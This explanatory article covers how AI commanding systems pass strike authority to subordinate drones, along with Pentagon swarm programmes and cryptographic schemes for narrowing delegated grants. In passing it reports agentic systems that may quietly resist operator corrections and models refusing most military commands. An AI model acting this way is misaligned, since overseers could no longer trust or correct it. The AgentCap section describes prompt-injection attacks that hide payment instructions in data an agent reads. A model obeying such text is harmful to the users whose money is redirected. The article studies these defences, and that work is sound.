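# Re-delegation of mission authority by AI commanders to subordinate autonomous units

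## AI systems that command other machines, and the authority they hold

Re-delegation of mission authority happens when a machine passes on to another machine some of the authority that a human commander gave it. The machine that passes on authority is a commanding system, an AI system that plans a military mission and gives tasks and authority to the drones, vehicles or software agents below it (its subordinate units). The trade press usually calls it an orchestrator. The human commander limits which actions the mission may include and against which kinds of target, as well as its area, duration and number of attacks. Together these limits make up the mission's envelope. Keeping a mission inside its envelope is hard even when a person is flying the drone, and it gets harder when several software steps separate the machine that fires from the person who set the limits.

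Armed forces want AI systems that command other machines mostly because they are short of people. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, where each drone in flight has its own operator. Commanders cannot spare the troops for that, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Earlier American experiments with groups of machines mostly left the machines little to decide. The US Navy's SWARM project put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST project used choreographed ones. If a machine is to decide for itself which drone should attack which target, somebody has to give it the authority to do so.

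### What a commanding system does

Older autonomous vehicles follow a script. Engineers write the mission as a large flowchart of if-then rules, and the vehicle cannot respond to anything they failed to foresee. A commanding system starts from a goal instead. In an example from New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, the operator of a scripted vehicle types an instruction to move forward ten metres, while the commander of a system called Fury can ask it to find the red vehicle. If Fury cannot see one, it can change its plan and send other drones to scout.

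Fury is made by Scout AI, a Californian start-up. According to Scout AI (2026), the commander states an intent, and Fury builds a mission plan and submits it to the commander for approval. Fury then gives each vehicle a task in ordinary language, follows the video and telemetry that come back, adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and finishes with an assessment of the damage. To control each vehicle, it reads the technical documentation and writes structured commands for that vehicle's software interface, without changing the flight controller. It does this with a vision-language-action model, which Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, describes as a model that takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a text instruction, and outputs instructions for the robot to carry out.

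An order to find the red vehicle doesn't specify which drone goes, what route it takes, or what to do if there are two red vehicles. The software decides these points, and it can decide them wrongly. Researchers whose work Defense One (2026) reported write that an agentic system (one that chooses its own steps towards a goal) can misinterpret an instruction, while a drone that follows waypoints cannot. An agentic system can also absorb a correction or resist an operator's assessment in ways that the people monitoring it do not see, and the researchers found no mechanism in current governance frameworks for detecting this. Defense One also cites a paper in which agents derived from the best-known language models rejected military commands about 98 percent of the time. That may be one reason companies like Scout AI retrain commercial models before giving them this kind of work.

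### Tasks, information and authority

A commanding system can give a unit a task, information, or authority, and ordinary speech often doesn't separate them. A task is a job to do, such as watching a road. Information is what the unit knows, including where a target is. Authority is what the unit is permitted to bring about. When a sergeant tells a soldier to take out the tank behind the barn, the order assigns the task, gives the location, and usually gives permission to destroy the tank. Soldiers seldom need to separate these parts, but somebody has to do so for a drone, because something must determine whether its weapon releases. Fury gives its tasks in natural language, so its orders to a drone could easily combine all three in the same way.

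In a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, four robotic vehicles divided scouting and support among themselves, while a human operator kept authority over weapons. The vehicles were built under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one vehicle, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it spotted a potential target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target roughly 300 yards away. The operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The operator therefore kept what the military calls engagement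 authority, the authority to order or carry out an attack on a target.

A unit can have a task that leads right up to an attack and still lack the authority to attack. It can also have the authority before anyone gives it a target, as when a drone has standing permission to attack any armoured vehicle in a given valley.

A human who decides on every attack must be reachable each time, but jamming can cut the link, and approving strikes one at a time slows down a swarm designed for speed. This creates pressure to delegate the decision to the machines, and public descriptions often leave it unclear how far down it has been delegated. On 8 January 2026 the US military flew one leader drone and three explosive drones against three simulated tanks. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives two accounts of the test. The narrator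 of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone identifies what to hit. The contractor Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The video would look the same whether the leader drone chose the targets or passed along a person's choice.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that falls somewhere in between. A human drew the map the drone relied on, and the drone then picked its own target and bombed it.

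### The Scout AI demonstration

In February 2026 Scout AI showed AI models delegating a strike to other AI models. TechSpot, drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes a sequence in which no human intervened in real time. At a site in central California, Fury Orchestrator received a command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a rough measure of its size) planned the mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and on drones. Each smaller model acted as an independent agent, issuing its own commands to the software that drives or flies the machine. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint, released its drones and directed them towards the target, an unarmed truck. Seconds later one drone received what TechSpot calls "computational clearance" and detonated its charge on impact.

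Scout AI's own account gives humans a larger role. The commander approves the plan before Fury executes it, and a human operator supervises. The two accounts are compatible if the person approved the plan at the start and watched from then on. But Scout AI also reports that once one of the aircraft had identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the supporting systems, adjusted their tasks and sequenced the follow-on actions by itself. The plan that ended in the explosion therefore differed in some details from the one the commander had approved. The main open question seems to be whether the approval covered any plan serving the same intent, or only certain changes, such as to route and timing but not to the target. The company does not answer this in its release.

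It is also unclear what issued the clearance further down the chain of command. It might have come from the large model, the smaller model on the ground vehicle, the drone's own model, or a separate program that compared the target with a list. These would be very different safeguards. Scout AI states that Fury enforces "operational authorities" along with timing, priorities and mission phasing, and its chief technology officer, Collin Otis, has said that the software works under defined rules of engagement. Neither statement explains how the software enforces these limits. If the model that writes the tasks also enforces the limits, it can misread the limits in the same way it misreads an order.

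The published accounts do not show whether the drone carried a record of what it was allowed to attack, whether anything outside the AI models could have blocked the detonation, or whether one of the smaller models could have handed the strike to another machine. According to Flaherty, Scout AI uses a tool that matches engineers' spoken notes from a field test with the video and telemetry. Such engineering records can show what each machine did, but they can show what it was permitted to do only if the system recorded those permissions.

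The demonstration is decent evidence that a large model can delegate a strike to smaller ones and that real vehicles will then carry it out. It is weak evidence about anything else, since a company was showing its own product against an unarmed truck. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs such systems to stay competitive, but he also said it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably and securely when similar civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping. Scout AI estimated at the time that it needed at least another year of development. The company has since raised more money, part of it for collaboration between multiple agents, and GovCon Wire puts its Pentagon contracts at $11 million.

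### Central, layered and leaderless swarms

How often an AI commander re-delegates authority depends partly on how its swarm is organised. In a central swarm, one system directs every machine. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes the orchestrator that the Pentagon wants in roughly this way, as a system above the control of individual platforms that lets commanders state objectives and constraints while machines handle the tactics. A central swarm may involve no re-delegation, because the commanding system can keep the authority to attack and have each drone release its weapon only on a direct command. The system does re-delegate that authority if it lets each drone attack on its own because contact is likely to be lost.

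In a layered swarm, intermediate machines each direct a few others. Scout AI's ground vehicle, which released its drones and sent them towards the truck, was one such machine. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, has asked industry for another, an uncrewed boat that can carry, launch, control and employ at least two drones capable of a strike. Re-delegation matters most in layered swarms, because an intermediate machine that can direct attacks on its own must have received that authority from above and may pass it down again. But a machine can direct others without holding that authority. For example, the boat could steer its drones while a human operator made every decision to strike.

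Leaderless swarms are an unusual case because the units divide roles among themselves and no machine is in charge. If each unit's authority comes directly from the human commander, two drones that swap roles exchange only tasks. But if a drone with a failing battery passes its unused permission to attack to a neighbour, that is also re-delegation, even though the drones are equals and nobody gave an order.

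### Where such systems stand in December 2026

The largest public effort is the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. It began on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). DIU's partners are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which continues an earlier programme for buying small drones in bulk. Companies compete to build software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into actions by a fleet of vehicles from different makers. The competition is a series of sprints, and a company that fails one drops out. NextGen Defense reports that the software must keep within the human operator's constraints and work without access to cloud data.

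The guidance for companies, which Breaking Defense quotes, warns that the orchestrator will sometimes lose contact with its operator. It requires the orchestrator to display the state of the link realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control", so that operators do not believe they can still stop a mission when they cannot. The same guidance gives sample orders, including one to hold position and await further tasking unless a threat crosses a named line. The order does not specify what the vehicles may do once a threat crosses that line, including whether they may shoot.

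The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, citing Bloomberg, describes a competition with five phases, the later of which include target acquisition and eventually engagement. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands, not control what drones do. OpenAI, which takes part through a partner company, is contributing only functions such as voice control and excludes weapons integration and target selection. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the entire project. The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme and will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The public therefore cannot yet judge how any competitor handles limits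 on a mission.

A second programme, Swarm Forge, leans towards the leaderless design. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office wants at least four drones from more than one vendor flying at once, with AI agents assigning roles among them. It also wants decentralised control, so that the loss of one drone does not stop the rest. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that the office asked for minimal intervention by operators and, in the same document, for "meaningful human command". Both could hold if the human sets the limits well beforehand and something reliable enforces them, but the office did not explain how it would meet both requirements.

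It also asked for drones that learn during a mission, adjusting their confidence thresholds and the types of object they classify. This requirement is awkward because learning can change what a drone attacks without any change to the envelope. Suppose the envelope permits attacks only on armoured vehicles, and the drone attacks when its recognition software identifies one with at least 90 percent confidence. If that threshold falls to 60 percent halfway through the mission, the drone will attack things it would previously have left alone.

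*DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the office selected 25 companies in June 2026, including AeroVironment and Anduril, for an event called Crucible 2. In its call for proposals, the office had conceded that the United States lacks the doctrine to use massed robotic systems. DefenseScoop noted that the call did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would fill that gap.

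Some of that work may fall to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets dates of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operating capability. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress. The other milestones listed in the article concern guidance to the armed forces, career fields for robotics, and powers to buy equipment. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an October open letter from the project's leaders, which was also mostly about procurement. None of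 the listed milestones covers which machines may pass authority to which others, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for human judgment over the use of force.

Other countries are also building swarms. NextGen Defense mentions a Singaporean trial with more than 100 autonomous drones and a "mothership" drone, and a swarm platform from a company in the United Arab Emirates that coordinates drones without satellite navigation. Swarms of any size could attack with or without a person approving each strike, so the number of drones does not show who holds the authority to attack.

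### An example mission, and the records it needs

A hypothetical mission helps show what would have to be in place. A human commander authorizes a commanding system, C, to attack armoured vehicles. C directs three machine group leaders, G1, G2 and G3, each with four armed drones and one unarmed scout. The envelope is as follows.

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Attack |
| Target class | Armoured vehicles |
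| Area | A box of 10 km by 10 km |
| Time window | 60 minutes |
| Number of engagements | At most 6 |

The commander has allowed six engagements by a formation of twelve armed drones. Even if each drone carries only one charge, the formation can make twice that many attacks, so something other than the hardware must enforce the limit.

Most designs begin with a grant, a signed record by which one party gives another the authority to act within an envelope. The signature is digital, a number that software computes from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't show whether the signer had the right to issue the grant, which is why grants come in sequences. The commander signs the first one, the root grant, and gives it to C. C uses that authority to sign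 a grant for G2, and G2 signs one for a drone. These three grants form the delegation chain, and the drone can present all of them when it is about to fire. No grant may be wider than the one before it.

An enforcement point is a component outside the AI model that checks the chain of grants before an action, such as weapon release, can happen. On a drone, it might be a small program between the autopilot and the release mechanism that blocks a command to fire if a signature fails, the grant has expired or the target lies outside the permitted area. Because the check runs outside the model, it still applies when the model misunderstands its orders. But the enforcement point can only check what it can measure. Time and position are fairly easy to measure unless someone jams the satellite signal. The enforcement point will usually have to rely on recognition software to identify the target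 as an armoured vehicle.

Computer security also distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a unit may do directly, while authority covers everything it can bring about, including through others. G2's scout has permission to fly, look and report, but it has no weapon and no permission to use one. If G2 sends an armed drone against whatever the scout reports as a tank, the scout can cause a strike by reporting one, even if it is mistaken or an enemy has deceived it. The scout therefore has considerable authority in the security sense, although it has no engagement authority in the narrower military sense.

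The distinction also matters for the proposal to use generative AI only to translate orders. A model that only translates needs no permission to fire. But it could mistranslate a commander's order to hold at the river as an order to attack there. If the drones are already authorized to attack there, every grant of authority in the chain will pass its check despite the error.

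## How a chain of grants is kept from widening

Computer scientists use the term "attenuation" for the rule that no grant may be wider than the one before it. A small program on a drone has to apply the rule without anyone to clarify what the commander meant, so "wider" needs an exact definition.

### Comparing two envelopes

A new envelope is no wider than the old one if it passes a comparison on each of the five fields in the example mission:

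- Each action is also in the old list.
- Each target class is in the old list, or is a kind of something in it, as a tank is a kind of armoured vehicle.
- The area lies entirely inside the old area.
- The time window opens no earlier and closes no later.
- The number of engagements is no greater.

A grant fails if it exceeds the grantor's authority in any field, even if it is narrower in the others. If C holds authority over a 10 km box for 60 minutes, C can't grant authority over a single square kilometre for 61 minutes.

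Some limits can only increase as authority passes down the chain. If the commander forbids attacks near a hospital, every grant further down must keep that exclusion and may add others. Likewise, a later grant may raise the minimum confidence for identifying a target but may not lower it.

A grant with a missing field can give more authority than intended. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) is a 1990s design for certificates that state what the holder of a key may do. In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison and colleagues (1999) explain that a certificate with no end date never expires. Lower in a chain, a missing end date does little harm because the end dates in the grants above still apply, but in a root grant it would give C permanent authority.

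A program also has to be able to compare the fields. It can check that one box lies inside another, but it can't reliably check whether "vehicles that look hostile" is narrower than "armoured vehicles". A system like Fury, which gives tasks in ordinary language, would have to write its grants separately in a stricter format.

Although the rule compares only neighbouring grants, it limits the whole chain. Call the root grant's envelope E₀ and the ones below it E₁, E₂ and so on, down to Eₖ for the unit that acts. We can show by induction that Eₖ is no wider than E₀. The rule requires E₁ to be no wider than E₀. If some Eᵢ is no wider than E₀, then Eᵢ₊₁ is also no wider than E₀, because the rule makes it no wider than Eᵢ and the relation is transitive on every field. An area inside an area inside the box is itself inside the box, and a number no greater than a number that is at most six is itself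 at most six.

The proof holds for a chain of any length, whether or not the machines behaved sensibly. A model that makes a mistake can sign a grant that is too wide, but a drone that checks the chain will reject it.

However, the proof covers only one chain at a time. C could give all six engagements to each of G1, G2 and G3 without breaking the rule, so limits on the total across units need a separate mechanism. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists such limits among the main unsolved problems in the field.

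### Checking a chain, from the drone back to the commander

Suppose C gives G1 the western half of the box, and G1 gives one of its drones, D1, a small part of that half. Distances run east and north from the south-west corner of the box. Each grant also states how many more times the recipient's authority may pass down the chain.

| Field | Commander to C | C to G1 | G1 to D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
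| Action | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Target class | Armoured vehicles | Armoured vehicles | Tanks |
| East | 0–10 km | 0–5 km | 1–3 km |
| North | 0–10 km | 0–10 km | 4–6 km |
| Time window | 14:00–15:00 | 14:05–14:50 | 14:20–14:35 |
| Engagements | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Further re-delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At 14:27 the AI model on D1 asks to attack a tank 2.1 km east and 5.3 km north. The enforcement point works backwards from the drone:

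1. The last grant names its recipient by a public key. The enforcement point sends a random number to the drone's key chip, which returns it with a signature. The signature matches the named key, so this is the drone that G1 meant.
2. G1 must have signed the last grant. The enforcement point takes G1's public key from the grant above, where C named G1 as the recipient. A signature by any other machine would fail here.
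3. The enforcement point compares D1's envelope with G1's, field by field. It also checks that the number of further re-delegations has gone down, from one to zero.
4. It repeats the signature, envelope and re-delegation checks one level up, on the grant that C signed for G1.
5. It verifies the root grant with the commander's public key, which the ground crew loaded before take-off. If commanders can cancel grants, it looks for all three on its latest list of cancellations.
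6. It compares the request with D1's own grant. The time, place and target class fit, and D1 has not yet used its one engagement.

The release mechanism receives the command only after that. Checking the time against D1's window is enough, because that window lies inside the two above it.

The drone needs to store only the commander's key to do this. Ellison and colleagues describe a similar case, a firewall protecting a Defense Department network. If the firewall kept a list of everyone with access, the list would be huge. It would also need lists of who may edit each part, and eventually it would hold a copy of the department's whole organisation. With chains of certificates, the firewall needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission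 on.

Now suppose G1 signs a grant for a second drone, D2, that covers 4 to 6 km east and otherwise matches D1's. Every signature is valid, and the area lies inside the commander's box. But G1 has authority only up to 5 km, so the grant fails at the third step. A simpler check that compared D2's grant directly with the commander's would have accepted it. C may have kept G1 out of the eastern half because G2's drones or friendly troops are there.

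SPKI software instead cuts a certificate that claims too much down to its overlap with the one above it. For time windows, the overlap runs from the later start time to the earlier end time, and the chain fails only if there is no overlap. Under this rule, D2 would have authority from 4 to 5 km. This is as safe as rejecting the grant and keeps the drone useful, but G1 would go on planning as if D2 covered ground that D2 cannot attack. Outright rejection therefore seems better for machines that plan around one another, provided D2 checks the grant when it arrives and not only when it is about to fire.

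### Who writes the narrower grant

G1 can write D1's grant itself, as in the example, or ask a central service to issue one.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a credential for cloud services that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short number called a digest. Nobody can produce the right digest without the key, or work back from the digest to the key. The service that controls a resource picks a secret root key K and an identifier for the credential, and computes the first digest:

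d₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

A holder who wants to pass on less than it has adds a restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat. It uses the digest it holds as the key for the next one:

d₁ = HMAC(d₀, caveat)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveat and d₁, but keeps d₀. The recipient can add another caveat in the same way, with d₁ as the key. It can't remove the first caveat, because it would need d₀ to compute a valid digest without that caveat. When somebody presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the whole sequence from K and compares the result with the last digest.

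With macaroons, nobody has to compare envelopes, because a request must satisfy every caveat. A later caveat that is looser than an earlier one therefore has no effect. If one caveat sets the expiry at 14:50 and a later one at 15:30, the macaroon still expires at 14:50. Macaroons are also fast. In the paper's measurements, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while one signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458.

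Checking a macaroon requires the secret key K, and anyone who has K can rewrite the caveats. A cloud company can keep K in its data centre, but a drone would have to carry it over enemy territory. If the whole formation shared one K, an enemy who extracted it from a captured drone could forge grants for all the others. Giving each drone its own K would limit the damage to that drone, but the commander's staff would then have to prepare a separate starting macaroon for each one.

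Public-key signatures avoid the problem, because a drone can check a signature without being able to produce one. Birgisson and colleagues sketch a version of macaroons that uses them. Each time a holder delegates, it creates a new pair of keys, certifies the public key for part of its own authority, and gives the secret key to the recipient. Delegating this way was slow in 2014, because creating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds.

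Biscuit, an open-source token, takes a similar approach. *Eclipse Biscuit* (Delafargue, 2024) describes it as inspired by macaroons, with public-key cryptography added and offline narrowing kept. A token's creator signs its first block, which sets out the authority, and later holders can add blocks, which can only restrict it. According to Biscuit's documentation, changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add more blocks. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* statistics show that developers were still changing the code in late November 2026.

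Large web services more often use a central issuer. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one web service limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it to requests that pass through several services. A service that has received a token sends it to an authorization server, names the system it wants to use next, and gets back a new token for that system. In the example mission, G1 would send its own grant to a server at headquarters and ask for one that suits D1.

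The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. Renewing the old token does not extend the new one, and whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the implementation. The new token can list the machines that held authority earlier in the chain, but the system that receives it must ignore them when it decides on access. A drone with such a token therefore couldn't repeat the containment check and would have to trust that the server had done it properly. The standard also permits tokens that name the original party but not the machine now acting for it, which would make the chain poor evidence after a strike.

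### Units out of contact

A central issuer receives every request, can apply new orders at once, and can keep a running total across all units. For a formation in steady contact with headquarters, these advantages may matter more than independence. But when the enemy jams the link, G1 can't get a grant for D1, however harmless the request. Headquarters could issue tokens in advance, but then it would have to guess which drone will need which area.

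Grants that the holder narrows itself are the better fit for units that expect to lose contact, since G1 needs only its own grant and key. The two methods can also work together. Madden (2024) describes OAuth tokens to which holders can add macaroon caveats, with the earliest expiry time taking precedence. Headquarters could issue the group leaders' grants before launch, and the leaders could write the drones' grants in flight. Madden also warns that macaroons have no formal standard, which matters if drones from several makers must read the same grant.

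A unit that can receive authority without contact can also keep it after the commander has cancelled it. Ellison and colleagues describe an early method in which issuers sent out lists of cancelled certificates whenever they had new cancellations to report. An attacker could keep a cancelled certificate in use by blocking delivery of the next list, for example by jamming, without breaking any cryptography. Under SPKI, a certificate that depends on such a list is therefore valid only if a current list is available.

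*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends that a system refuse any action it cannot verify, even during a network outage. Applied to armed drones, this rule lets an enemy disarm a formation by jamming it, and autonomous drones are supposed to keep working when jammed. Refusing still seems the safer way for weapons to fail, but a commander whose troops depend on the drones may disagree.

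Short time windows are a compromise. D1's grant lasts 15 minutes, so D1 can act on it for at most that long if the commander's cancellation doesn't arrive. Even with a perfect link, a small gap remains because a cancellation can arrive while the drone is already carrying out the attack.

Macaroons also allow a caveat that requires fresh proof from a third party. In cloud services, this might be a login server's confirmation that a user is still logged in. A commander could use such a caveat to require an operator's approval for each attack on a certain class of target, while letting the drones attack other targets on their own. The drones would then need a link only for attacks that require approval.

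### Limits on the length of a chain

The SPKI working group argued over whether a certificate should limit how far its authority can be delegated. Some members wanted no limit, some wanted a yes/no flag for permission to delegate, and some wanted a counter that set the maximum number of further steps. The original design had a counter, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. Somebody might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A counter also limits only the depth of a chain. With two re-delegations allowed, C could authorize 100 group leaders who each authorize 100 armed drones, for a total of 10,000 drones within the limit.

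The group chose the flag. Its example was the US Commerce Department, which might let software makers declare their own encryption products exportable. The department would want a legal agreement with each maker, so it would not let the makers pass the permission on.

The counter looks better for a military formation, since planners usually know before launch how many layers there will be. With the flag, the commander can allow C to delegate, and C can allow G1 to, but the commander then has to rely on G1 to set the last flag to "no", because nothing stops G1 from allowing D1 to delegate as well. With the counter, the number must fall at every step, so the chain ends where the commander decided.

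Neither a flag nor a counter can stop a unit from acting for another. Suppose D1 may attack but may not re-delegate, and D9, a drone with no grant, sends it a request. D1 could lend D9 its secret key, keep the key but sign whatever D9 asks it to sign, or carry out the requested attack itself. A ban on issuing grants would prevent none of these, because D1 issues no grant in any of them. Computer scientists often cite *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) for this argument, but Ellison and colleagues had recorded a version of it four years earlier, as the case for having no limit on re-delegation. Supporters of having no limit added that a ban could backfire by encouraging people to share their keys.

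The working group accepted the argument but kept the flag, assuming that people would value their keys too much to lend them or that hardware would prevent copying. A drone has no such self-interest, so hardware that prevents copying matters more.

### Binding a grant to hardware

A macaroon normally works for anyone who has a copy, so an enemy who recorded one from a radio link could use it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that prevents this by requiring a message signed with a particular secret key. If that key is stored in a chip that never releases it, a copied grant is useless in any other machine, and D1 can't share its key with D9.

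The chip alone doesn't stop D1 from signing on D9's behalf. D9's enforcement point could send its random number, D9 could forward it to D1 by radio, and D1's chip could return a valid signature. Ellison and colleagues noted that the lack of a network connection might prevent such a signing service, but drones in a swarm communicate constantly. A better defence is for the enforcement point to accept signatures only from the chip wired to it on the same circuit board.

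D1 can still attack at D9's request regardless of the hardware, because it uses its own grant, key and explosive. The containment rule does not address this misuse of valid authority.

Hardware can also enforce a distinction that SPKI dropped, between the right to delegate a permission and the right to use it. The SPKI working group saw no point in letting a party delegate a permission it could not use, because that party could create a second key pair and delegate to itself. With weapons, the commander could list in the root grant the chips that may receive authority to attack. G1 could then pass that authority to its drones but not to itself, since a key it made in software would not be on the list.

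None of this helps much if the enemy captures a working drone. Its chip will keep signing, and its grants stay valid until they expire or a cancellation reaches the enforcement point.

### AgentCap, a test on software agents

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a containment rule into a working system for AI agents and then attacked it. The agents are language models that use software tools, such as a payment service. When the model proposes an action, a separate policy engine decides whether to allow it and, if so, signs a short-lived token. In the banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A gateway checks the token before the request reaches the tool.

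An agent that holds a token can delegate to another agent in the same session. The child's token must meet five conditions:

- The action is the same as the parent's.
- The resource, meaning the thing the agent acts on, is the same.
- The budget of calls is no larger.
- The expiry time is no later.
- The number of further delegations allowed is strictly smaller.

The gateway follows the chain from the acting agent back to the policy engine, checking signatures, containment and cancellation at every step. It repeats the full check each time instead of relying on an earlier result. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median check time of about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain with three levels of delegation, so on similar hardware the check would hardly delay a drone.

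Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their main tests with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. The tests used 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A bank record, for instance, might contain an order to send money to the attacker. AgentCap lets the policy's author mark certain details, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. It then blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text.

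| Test and model | Successful attacks, without AgentCap | Successful attacks, with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

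On AgentDojo the agents remained about as useful under attack as before, while on InjecAgent they lost 8 to 12 percentage points. AgentCap also reduced task completion when there was no attack, by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, and by 11.7 and 5.9 points on InjecAgent. It still did better than Progent, an earlier defence in which the model writes its own policies for each task. Under attack on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 74.88 percent of tasks with AgentCap and 59.64 percent with Progent.

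Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to make the model write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others worked because the policy's author had not marked a detail as sensitive or a source as untrusted, so the gateway applied the policy correctly and still let them through. A drone's enforcement point would be just as exposed to a badly written root grant.

These are good results against hidden instructions, but they provide little evidence about delegation, because neither collection is built around agents that pass authority to each other. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately, in small controlled scenarios with nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. AgentCap rejected all nine. They also ran 593 software tests, some of which covered delegation. The scenarios and tests are reasonable evidence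 that the code follows the rule, and the proof by induction shows that a chain following the rule cannot widen, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and GPT-5.4's answers vary from run to run, so nobody knows how much the figures would change in a second run. They wrote the policies by hand from the descriptions of the benchmarks' tools and tasks, then froze them before the runs. This was fair, but a real mission would be harder to describe in advance. The attacks were the same with and without AgentCap, so the figures don't show how well it would stop an attacker who had studied its policies.

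For the example mission, the main obstacle is that a child token keeps its parent's action and resource unchanged. If the resource is the commander's 10 km box, C could give G1 fewer engagements and less time but could not confine it to the western half. C could ask the policy engine for a separate token for each half, but only while in contact with the engine. The proof could easily cover a shrinking area, since area is just another field, but AgentCap doesn't do this. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work, and allied forces that share a swarm would need it.

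AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent whenever the gate refuses a request or an action turns out abnormal. After two such events, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after three, AgentCap revokes all its tokens and isolates it. This contains a misbehaving agent quickly, but in combat an enemy might be able to disable a drone by tricking it into three forbidden requests, for example with decoys outside its area.

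### What the guarantee assumes

The proof shows that no valid chain is wider than its root, but this limits what a drone does only if the drone can't attack without presenting a valid chain. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means the system must check every action when it happens. A maintenance port that can trigger the release mechanism would violate it, and so would a backup mode that skips the check when the computer restarts. One-way attack drones are a harder case because the drone itself is the weapon. In the Scout AI demonstration, the charge detonated on impact. An enforcement point that controls only the fuse can keep the charge from exploding, but a heavy drone that dives into a car will still do damage. Preventing that would require the check to cover the flight path too.

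The keys must also be safe. The damage a stolen key can do depends on its place in the chain. With D1's key, an enemy can use D1's grants but can't re-delegate them. With G1's key, the enemy can write new grants, but only for the western half, until 14:50, and for at most two engagements each. With the commander's key, the enemy could write any root grant, and every drone would accept it. SPKI offers some protection because its certificates can require several parties to act together. If two of three officers had to sign before C received its authority, one stolen key would not be enough.

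Both machines in a grant must also interpret its terms the same way. Bucci and Lu warn that systems run by different organisations may enforce the same limit differently. They add that a human delegate might notice an ambiguity and ask about it, whereas a machine does whatever its rules permit. In the example, G1 narrowed "armoured vehicles" to "tanks". The comparison works only if D1's software also lists a tank as a kind of armoured vehicle and both machines classify the same objects as tanks. Positions can also be misinterpreted when drones from different makers measure them from different reference points.

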